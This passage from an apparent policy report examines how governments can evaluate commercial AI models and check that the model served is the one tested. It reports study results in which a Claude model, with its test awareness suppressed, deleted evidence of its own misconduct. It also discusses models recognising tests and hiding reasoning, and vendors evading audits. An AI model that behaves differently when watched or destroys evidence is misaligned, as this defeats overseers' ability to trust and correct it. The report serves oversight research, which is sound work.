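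Editing text can't remove a model's awareness of being tested if the model never writes it down, so Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers first compared an early snapshot with the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities" were among those whose activity had risen most. The researchers then suppressed 10 such features and four directions derived from contrasting prompts, one at a time, on 100 invented scenarios. In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nobody was logging changes.

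Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to between 1% and 5% for some directions, and to 8–9% at most. In the scenario with the maintenance window, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Suppressing 10 randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, which is some evidence that the effect wasn't just damage from steering.

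With Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness suppressed, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on a set about financial crime. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 invented scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage ones, so Sonnet 4.5 still did better. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue goals of its own. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement over earlier models.

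That seems like a fair reading, with a few reservations. The 8–9% is the worst of 14 results, and with only 100 scenarios, the 95% interval around a rate of 8% runs from about 4% to 15%. The random control matched the strength of the SAE features but not that of the four directions from prompts, which varied in strength. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical caution, in which case suppressing them would have removed some of the caution too.

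Anthropic has repeated the exercise on newer models. According to Apollo Research, suppressing signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview somewhat increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. For Mythos Preview, whose system card came out in April 2026, Anthropic also used probes and a tool that turns activations into text. It found unverbalised awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced awareness in 0.8%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar gap in Opus 4.6. Awareness as measured by NLAs exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness.

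An evaluator without access to a model's internals can make the model less likely to recognize a test by making the test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. A government office has an advantage because it can build tests from its own work. The GenAI.mil test office could use past logistics requests and let the model work in a copy of the system its staff use. But it could check whether the model had recognized the test only by reading what the model wrote.

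### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo Research argues from these results that outside evaluators now need white-box access to test for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless throughout an evaluation. Reading its reasoning reveals test awareness only when the model writes it down, and more capable models may do so less. Apollo therefore asks for access to raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, activations and versions with reduced safeguards. Where a vendor steers against evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get a version of the model that they can steer in the same way.

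The last request is the most persuasive, because the vendor has already decided that its own tests need steering. A government that tests only the unsteered model is running a weaker version of the vendor's test. Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results. The Sonnet 4.5 card doesn't support a claim that strong, since steering made no difference in the financial-crime scenarios. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but that doesn't weaken its argument for matching the vendor's methods.

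Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) extends the argument to snapshots of a model taken during training. Halfway through training, a model might reason openly about gaming the process, then learn to stop writing this down before release. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss it. Apollo proposes starting with the least intrusive arrangement, in which the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them on the snapshots and returns the transcripts. Querying the snapshots directly would be better because the evaluator could follow up on what it found. Later, the evaluator would inspect the training data and the developer's record of what it changed after seeing bad behaviour.

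Snapshot tests can run during training, so they needn't delay a release, as longer evaluations are often criticized for doing. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen the kind of stable, concealed goal it worries about emerge in a real model. The first step is easier to justify by how little it requires than by the evidence that it would find anything.

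### Reasons to distrust the results

Tools that read a model's internals raise false alarms, and a larger share of their flags are false when the fault is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags 95 of these along with about 10,000 honest replies, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. This is less of a problem in an audit than in monitoring, because an auditor can follow up a flag with more questions. But following up doesn't always settle the matter, and it didn't for UK AISI's blue team with Cedar.

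The rule for combining readings also affects the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as aware of a test if any one of 50 sampled NLA passages indicated it. If each passage had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged even if none showed awareness. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, so they use 4% as a rough noise floor and recommend comparing rates between tests without treating them as exact. The method can also miss obvious cases. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model had openly written down.

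A feature may not mean what its label suggests. On the financial-crime test for Sonnet 4.5, the feature that rose most over training had the label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", although the test had nothing to do with sex. The feature might respond to role-play in general, but the label alone isn't enough to confirm that. NLAs avoid labels but invent details. One named a specific source that a text about Korean historical records never mentioned. Their claims about a text's general theme are right more often than their claims about specifics, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These checks work for claims about the text, which a reader can verify, but nobody can check a claim about what a model "believes" in the same way.

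Results also transfer poorly. In AuditBench, tools that helped on models trained from documents often made things worse on models trained from conversations. A probe or SAE made for one vendor's model won't run meaningfully on another's, because the numbers in h have different meanings and h often has a different length. Tools transfer better within a model family. Anthropic's SAE, trained on one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, worked well on other snapshots, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model. A government could therefore reuse its tools after a vendor's minor update, but would probably have to build new ones when it changed vendor.

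Outsiders may also struggle to reproduce a vendor's findings. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. The effect depended on small details of the set-up and apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public API. A government with only that API could not confirm or refute the finding.

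### Staff and computing power

Computing needs vary widely by method. Holding Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits per weight takes 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need 25 such processors for the weights alone. Probing and steering take little computing beyond running the model. Training an NLA takes more. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main training stage took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that is about $1,700. The finished NLA is slow to use because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Using it on every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

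These costs would be many times higher for a frontier model, and most would fall on whoever holds the weights. CAISSI could far more easily afford to probe and steer models on a vendor's machines than to train its own SAEs and NLAs for every new model.

Skilled people are harder to find than processors. A government team would probably need at least four people, about the size of UK AISI's blue team: two who know interpretability well, an engineer who can run very large models, and someone who can write realistic scenarios and recognise misbehaviour in the relevant field. The team would also need time to adapt its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their 56 models to develop theirs, and found that raw output from SAEs and activation oracles was too long and noisy for an agent to use without several rounds of filtering.

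A team can do much of this preparation without vendors. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, agent and training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for open models, so the team can practise on models with hidden behaviours that others already know about. If the vendor then offers only a week of access, the team would do best to ask for the vendor's own SAE and steering directions, be sceptical of their labels, and spend most of its time on scaffolded prompting.

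## Checking that the model served is the model tested

Whatever kind of access an evaluator has, its findings describe one configuration of a model at the time of the test. They help a government office only if its staff later use the same configuration. The office usually can't see which configuration the vendor is running, and the vendor can change it without changing the model's name.

### Why the two can differ without bad faith

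Large models are expensive to run, and a host can cut the cost by compressing the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. This compression, called quantisation, often has little effect on benchmark scores. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the compressed version scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%.

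Vendors also change what surrounds the weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes Anthropic made in March and April 2026 that worsened Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic first lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. It then introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had sat idle for over an hour. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies, and later found that this lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company says its API was unaffected. An office that had tested Opus 4.6 through the API could have repeated its test in April and got the same scores while its programmers were using a worse assistant.

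Server faults can also change an API's output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, and the rate on Google's Vertex AI stayed below 0.0004%, so a customer's chance of being affected depended on where they bought the model. Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

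Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim customers cannot directly check.

### Rerouted and weakened answers

Some newer services send some requests to older models by design. Claude Opus 5.5 runs classifiers on every request. Flagged hacking requests can go to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests in virology, toxicology or molecular design can go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a logistics officer who attaches a manual on toxic cargo might get an older model without having asked about anything sensitive. Anthropic's apps switch models by default and notify the user. Anthropic is also refining the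 classifiers to factor in how much it trusts an account, so an evaluator and an ordinary employee may be treated differently for the same prompt.

Through the API, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the customer has turned on fallback to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that once a conversation has fallen back, its later requests go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The replies to those requests don't mark the switch, but each includes the name of the model that wrote it. An evaluator who doesn't record that name could average results from two models into one score.

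OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that the company may similarly send GPT-5.2 any requests that look like hacking. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's plan to notify users of this in its Codex coding tools, which suggests that they at first got no notice. On the API, OpenAI may instead revoke access temporarily and return an error. Someone testing through the API could therefore record an error where a Codex user gets an older model's answer.

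In June 2026 Anthropic weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the user. This happened when the model detected requests about building frontier AI models, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes the methods listed in the system card: changing the prompt, steering, or a light form of fine-tuning. After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that an earlier version of the card described the initial safeguards.

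Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because all of that traffic concerned one subject, an evaluator using the public model to find out how far it could speed up AI research might have received weakened answers to most of the relevant questions and mistaken them for the limit of the model's ability.

A vendor can also submit one version for testing and release another. In April 2025 Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick appeared on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people vote between pairs of answers. Meta had customised this version to please human voters. Meta's launch announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (both quoted in Willison, 2025). The customised model gave consistently longer and more heavily formatted replies,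 with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version later ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. LMArena could compare the two versions because Meta had published the weights of the released one. With a closed model, it would have depended on the vendor to supply the right version.

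### Comparing two sets of answers

An outside evaluator can use a two-sample test, collecting one set of answers from a reference version of the model and another from the service, then testing whether both could have come from the same source. Looking for identical answers doesn't work, because models pick tokens at random. Even with the randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between commercial services and their own copies of two open models across 100 prompts.

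The best-known test of this kind comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are two reference answers, q and q′ are two answers from the service, and E is an average over pairs. Suppose that two reference answers typically agree at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two answers from the service. If both come from the same model, a reference answer and a service answer should also agree at about 12, and the statistic is about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 6.

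To find out whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the evaluator can pool the answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the statistic for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value that large, the evaluator treats the difference as statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues tried this by asking models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights.

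The test also detected retraining. After Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on computer code for 42 steps, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. An office can therefore detect a change without having to guess what the vendor changed.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers send prompts, in summer 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning that they matched Meta's published weights at neither 32-bit nor 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints all failed, and its version of Llama-3-8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and Gao and colleagues disclose this interest.

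A failed test shows that the answers differ, but they are not necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39) between the size of the test statistic and the gap in accuracy on programming problems.

The 77.4% may also overstate the test's power. When Cai and colleagues ran the test on smaller models with 8-bit weights, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% expected by chance. The two teams calculated significance in slightly different ways, which may explain part of the difference. Before relying on the test, an office should measure its power on a known alteration of a similar model.

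### Who holds the reference

Anyone can produce reference answers for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the evaluator can ask the vendor for them, but then the vendor supplies both the reference answers and the answers being checked. The evaluator can instead save answers from its own test and compare later answers with those. This shows whether the service has changed since the test, but not whether the vendor supplied the right version for the test.

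An office could also compare a model on GenAI.mil with the same model on the vendor's public API. This would reveal a difference between the two, but not a change the vendor had made to both. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses a similar method to check relays, which resell access to models. It builds a fingerprint of each claimed model from a reference endpoint, compares the relays with it, and estimates what share of their traffic does not go to the claimed model.

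These tests are more sensitive when the service returns token probabilities, which the evaluator can compare directly with the reference model's. Cai and colleagues call this the strongest software method but say it is still not accurate enough, because the probabilities shift slightly with the hardware and the serving software. In March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic returned none.

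Other methods need probabilities only from the reference model. The rank-based uniformity test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), takes one answer from the service for each prompt and typically 100 from the reference model. It ranks the service's answer among the 100 by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the service runs the reference model, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end are evidence of a different model. The test needs the reference weights, so for a closed model only the vendor, or someone working on its machines, could run it.

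Recent papers are mostly about false accusations. An honest host may use a different system prompt or temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), and *CertClaim* (2026) criticises earlier tests for treating any such change as a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two by scoring each answer as

z = (S − μ) / σ,

where S is how surprising the answer is to the claimed model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that surprise for its own answers at the same temperature. Honest changes to the settings shift the whole batch together, while a substitute produces individual answers that look odd at any temperature. According to *API-TAIL*, some earlier tests that accept the same honest settings couldn't detect a 10% substitution at all with 200 requests.

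Comparing text may be the wrong check when the model works as an agent. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which tool a model chooses when several would do the job, and it told apart all 630 pairs of model versions it was tested on. *CertClaim* objects that a new system prompt could also change these choices.

An office that repeats any of these tests needs to allow for false alarms. Twelve monthly tests of an unchanged model have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm at a 5% threshold, and an 11% chance at a 1% threshold.

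### If 1% of traffic goes elsewhere

Suppose a vendor sends 1% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. The chance that n queries reach the cheaper model at least once is

1 − 0.99^n,

which first exceeds 95% at n = 299. On average, three of those 299 answers come from the substitute. The evaluator still has to notice them, and a single answer seldom identifies the model that wrote it, since a good model sometimes answers badly and a cheaper one often answers well.

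Average accuracy barely changes when a substitute model answers 1% of queries. If the advertised model gets 70% of questions right and the substitute 60%, the mixture gets 69.9%. An evaluator who knew the advertised model's accuracy exactly would still need about 840,000 queries before that difference was twice its standard error.

The kernel statistic has the same problem. It measures the squared distance between the two models' average answers. If a share r of the traffic comes from the substitute, the average moves only r of the way, so the statistic shrinks to r² of its full size. It falls to 4% at 20% substitution and to 0.01% at 1%. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' results for 70-billion-parameter Llama models, where the test did no better than chance once only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version.

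Scoring each answer separately, as *API-TAIL* does, is much more efficient. Suppose a score flags half of the substitute's answers and 1% of genuine ones. If the substitute produces 1% of answers, the share flagged rises from 1% to 1.49%, an increase of twice its standard error after about 1,650 queries.

These figures assume that each query has an independent 1% chance. In Anthropic's 2025 fault the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Three hundred messages in three conversations would have been closer to three tests than to 300. The evaluator should start a new conversation for each query, and spread the queries over time and over the routes that its staff use. At the 16% rate of the worst hour, 18 separate queries would have had a 95% chance of reaching the fault. At Google's rate, the same chance would have required about 750,000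 queries.

If the vendor can recognise the evaluator's account, it can send that account to the genuine model every time, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars for emissions tests. The evaluator would then never see the substitute, however many queries it ran. The vendor may not even need to recognise the account, because repeated prompts and known benchmark questions also reveal an audit, as Cai and colleagues point out. An office is harder to spot if it queries the model from ordinary staff accounts, with prompts taken from real work and one answer per prompt.

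### Hashes and hardware attestation

The stronger methods check the computation instead of guessing from the answers which model produced them. The first starts with a hash, a short string calculated from a file, here the file of model weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so a vendor can publish it without revealing them.

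The evaluator records the hash of the weights when it runs its tests. Later, the serving machine loads the model inside a secure enclave. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded, that software hashes the weights, and the chip signs the result with a key its manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes before sending any prompts. The tests also have to run on a machine checked in this way, because otherwise the vendor could give the evaluator the hash of a model that nobody had tested.

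Cai and colleagues measured how much the enclave slowed Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, it cut tokens per second by 2.9% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, it cut the speed by 15%. The slowdown could be quite different for a frontier model spread over many processors.

Attestation replaces trust in the vendor with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken secure enclaves, often with physical access to the hardware, and the host that the government wants to check has that access.

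Attestation also covers only what the signed measurement includes. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout the Claude Code episode. It could also have matched for Fable 5, since steering, changed prompts and light, LoRA-style fine-tuning all leave the original weights unchanged. To be useful, the measurement has to cover the system prompt, any added weights, the classifiers and the software that routes requests. Someone also has to read that software, and Cai and colleagues think vendors would need to build it from open-source parts. British inspectors of Huawei's telecoms equipment had similar trouble confirming that the code they had reviewed was the code running in the networks.

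### Re-running requests

A government can also check past answers by keeping its own record of prompts and replies, picking some at random, and having those prompts run again on reference weights with the same settings. The vendor can't know in advance which requests the government will pick, so recognising an evaluator's account no longer helps the vendor.

Because the repeated answer won't match the original word for word, the checker can calculate how likely the reference model was to write the original, as the tests above do. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter version in which both runs use the same random numbers to choose tokens. If the server runs the reference model, the two runs should then choose nearly all the same tokens, so even one long answer may give strong evidence.

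If the check nearly always recognises a substituted answer, re-running 299 requests gives a 95% chance of detecting substitution that affects 1% of answers. On a platform with 1.7 million requests a day, that adds less than 0.02% to one day's computing. The check is harder to arrange for a closed model, because someone other than the vendor's serving team has to control the reference weights and the vendor has to disclose the full prompt and settings behind each answer. A sealed copy of the weights on the vendor's premises, with its hash recorded at test time, would meet the first requirement.

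### Cryptographic proofs

With a proof of inference, the vendor publishes a hash-like commitment to its weights. It then attaches a mathematical proof to each answer, showing that those weights produced it from that prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights and without trusting the vendor or the hardware.

Proving which weights produced a prediction has so far taken too much computation to be practical for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. A language model makes a prediction for every token, so at that speed a 500-token reply would take about two weeks. That estimate doesn't apply to newer systems designed for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial. A proof also doesn't establish that the committed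 weights are the ones the government tested, or that the vendor didn't alter the prompt before running the model, unless the commitment covers those too.

### What a government buyer can use

| Method | Needed from the vendor | Who or what the buyer trusts | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test against saved answers | Nothing beyond ordinary access | Its own earlier sample | Often under a dollar per audit | Misses small or targeted substitutions; honest changes set it off |
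| Attested hash | Suitable hardware, hashes, software open to review | The chip's manufacturer | About 3–16% in speed on one small model | Hardware attacks; covers only what the hardware measures |
| Re-running sampled requests | Reference weights under independent control, full settings | Whoever controls the reference | Small, in proportion to the sample | Needs weights that vendors rarely release |
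| Proof of inference | A commitment and a proof for each answer | Mathematics | Too high for large models | Not yet practical |

A government can avoid most of this problem for an open-weight model by hosting the weights itself and recording their hash. Running a frozen copy of a closed model on a classified network also removes many causes of drift.

An office that uses a closed model through a commercial service can start with the test in the first row of the table. On the day of its main evaluation, it should save several answers to each of a few dozen private prompts, using the same app or cloud service that its staff will use. It can repeat the collection every month, log the model name returned with every reply, and investigate when the test fails. This would probably catch a new version, heavy compression or a widespread fault, but would be unlikely to catch a fault affecting 0.8%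 of requests or a hidden restriction on a subject missing from its prompts.

Attestation is the most realistic of the stronger methods for a closed model, because the hardware exists and the slowdown seems tolerable. The vendor has to agree to it, which Cai and colleagues identified as the main barrier in 2025, but a large buyer can make that agreement a condition of purchase. The contract would also have to state which changes require a new test. A quick statistical check might be enough after a move to different servers, but the Claude Code case suggests that even one new line in the system prompt should require rerunning the main benchmarks.

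## What the vendor can see of a government's tests

A government office that tests a commercial AI service with private prompts has to send those prompts to the vendor. Encryption protects them in transit, but the vendor's servers must decrypt them before the model can process them. Running the model on an air-gapped government server would keep the prompts hidden from the vendor, as would some designs that use secure enclaves. With ordinary API access, the privacy of a test depends on what the vendor records and who may look at those records.

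### One request, from arrival to deletion

If the office uses OpenAI's API to ask GPT-6 Astra how to move toxic industrial chemicals through a damaged port, the request carries a key that belongs to a registered organisation, so OpenAI knows which organisation sent it. The model may refuse, and separate classifiers screen the exchange. OpenAI also looks for abuse afterwards and acts against the people behind it. Since GPT-5.6, its safeguards have included classifiers that read the model's activations, which the evaluator can't see.

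By default, OpenAI then logs the prompt, the reply and the classifiers' results. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. It doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which apply to the company's most capable models, staff can't read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days, but may keep flagged ones and any that the law requires it to keep. The question about toxic cargo is much more likely to be flagged than the one about spare tyres, so vendor staff are most likely to read and keep an evaluator's most sensitive prompts.

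### Zero retention and the strongest models

Zero data retention keeps prompts and replies out of these logs, but it requires the vendor's approval and doesn't cover everything. OpenAI's batch service, fine-tuning service and hosted evaluation tool can all store data until the customer deletes it, even with zero retention on. An office that uploaded a benchmark to the evaluation tool would probably be giving OpenAI the correct answers as well as the questions. OpenAI also classes the templates that customers supply to fix the format of a reply as system data, not customer content, so an office that wrote its answer options into a template might leave part of the test unprotected.

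| Model | What the vendor keeps by default | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models on the API | Prompts, replies and classifier results, for up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval, for some services |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | The same | Only with Private Safety Processing |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Prompts and replies, for at least 30 days | Temporary option for eligible customers' internal use |
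| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Prompts and replies, for at least 30 days | Not offered in the published terms |
| Other Claude models | Depends on the customer's agreement | Available to eligible customers |

The vendors' most capable hacking models have stricter terms. In April 2026 OpenAI's top tier of cyber users might have had to give up zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Customers can now use GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026 and rated Critical for cybersecurity, with zero retention if they set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for misuse across related requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls, and that OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. OpenAI is also developing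 a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

Anthropic's rules for Mythos and Fable apply on every platform that offers the models, including other companies' clouds. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get a temporary zero-retention option for the Fable models, but not for Mythos, which only approved partners can use. The option is a stopgap until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, is available. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

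Both companies can change these terms. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer after giving written notice, and in cases of severe risk its staff may then read flagged content. Anthropic can withdraw its temporary option. A government can negotiate its own terms in place of these commercial ones, but it should make sure they can't change during a test.

Google also restricts its most permissive hacking model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Google therefore knows who is using the model, regardless of how much of their prompts it keeps.

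### What a government gives away

Test questions can reveal what a government knows or fears. If an evaluator asks whether a model can exploit an unpublished flaw in a naval supply system, the vendor learns that the flaw exists. The topic alone may be sensitive, for example if a defence account suddenly sends hundreds of questions about one chemical agent. Private Safety Processing only partly hides this, because OpenAI still learns from an alert what type of activity the system detected.

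Questions also lose their value if a model learns them. In October 2026, Scale AI and CAISSI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, stressed that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that models have never seen.

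If a model that scored 50% on DualChem later learned the answers to 120 of the questions, its score would rise to 60%. A government could mistake this for a real gain in dangerous chemistry skills. Leaked questions could also make a model look safer, if a vendor trained it to refuse those questions but not similar ones. Any vendor whose closed model Scale queried through an API has received the questions, though not necessarily the answers. The vendor may have promised not to train on them, but Scale and CAISI can't see whether it keeps that promise.

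In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, then disclosed that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch later acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had promised verbally not to train on them. Some mathematicians who had written problems complained that they hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Because nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that it had trained on the problems, critics could damage confidence in the score without showing that it had.

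A vendor that recognises the evaluator can treat it differently, for example by substituting another model, as the previous section explained. It could also relax a classifier for the evaluator's account, give it faster servers, or have staff watch its work. Zero retention doesn't prevent this, because the vendor knows whose account it is when the request arrives.

The vendor may also learn the results before the government has decided what to do about them, because it has the questions and replies and its own experts can often grade the replies. A vendor that saw its model failing could prepare a public response or lobby against a restriction before the evaluators had finished their report. Sharing results early can be useful, as it was when CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but in that case the government chose when to share them.

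### Why evaluators look like attackers

Vendors keep logs mainly to catch misuse, and with good reason, since some attacks don't show up in a single request. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Requests that each look like ordinary research can also add up to a cyberattack, as an OpenAI representative explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

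A good evaluator produces the same patterns as an attacker, whether by searching automatically for new attacks, as CAISI does, or by repeating dangerous tasks to measure a model's best performance. A system that couldn't detect this behaviour would also miss real attackers. Legitimate security workers already have this problem, and many have faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

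Vendors deal with this by vetting these users and then refusing them less often. OpenAI does so through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, which has a separate application form for governments. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and planned work. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, a customer needs separate approval, a designated project and an approved internet address. Each request for reduced refusals must also carry a setting that identifies it as part of the programme. This removes many mistaken refusals, but OpenAI also learns who is testing, roughly what they are testing and which requests belong to the test, so an evaluator cannot get reduced refusals and remain anonymous.

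Vendors also have reason to worry about the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's password, could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. They recommend accounts that expire automatically and records of who connected and what they did. If the vendor holds those records, it has a detailed account of the government's methods. The government could instead keep the records and open them to the vendor after an incident, much as Private Safety Processing leaves the text with the customer.

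### Countermeasures

**Zero data retention** mainly helps against leaks into training and against staff who might read old conversations. If the vendor keeps its promise not to store the conversations, there is no copy to misuse or steal, but the government can't inspect the vendor's computers to check. The vendor still recognises the account, can still learn the subject from an alert, and can choose to look at results as the model produces them.

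If the government holds the encryption keys, the promise about stored data is easier to rely on. An employee, or a thief who broke into the storage, would find only unreadable text, and the government could withdraw the key when the test ended. The model can only process readable text, though, so the keys don't protect against a vendor that copies questions as they come in. They also don't hide the evaluator's identity.

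Buying the model through a cloud host moves some of the records to another company. For GPT-5.6 Cyber on Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and customers don't have to share data with OpenAI, according to HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026). Retained prompts similarly stay with Amazon or Google when customers use Claude through those companies' main model services. This may keep test results from the model's developer, but the host can see them. An office comparing Claude with Gemini through Google's cloud would store its tests of Claude with Google, Gemini's developer.

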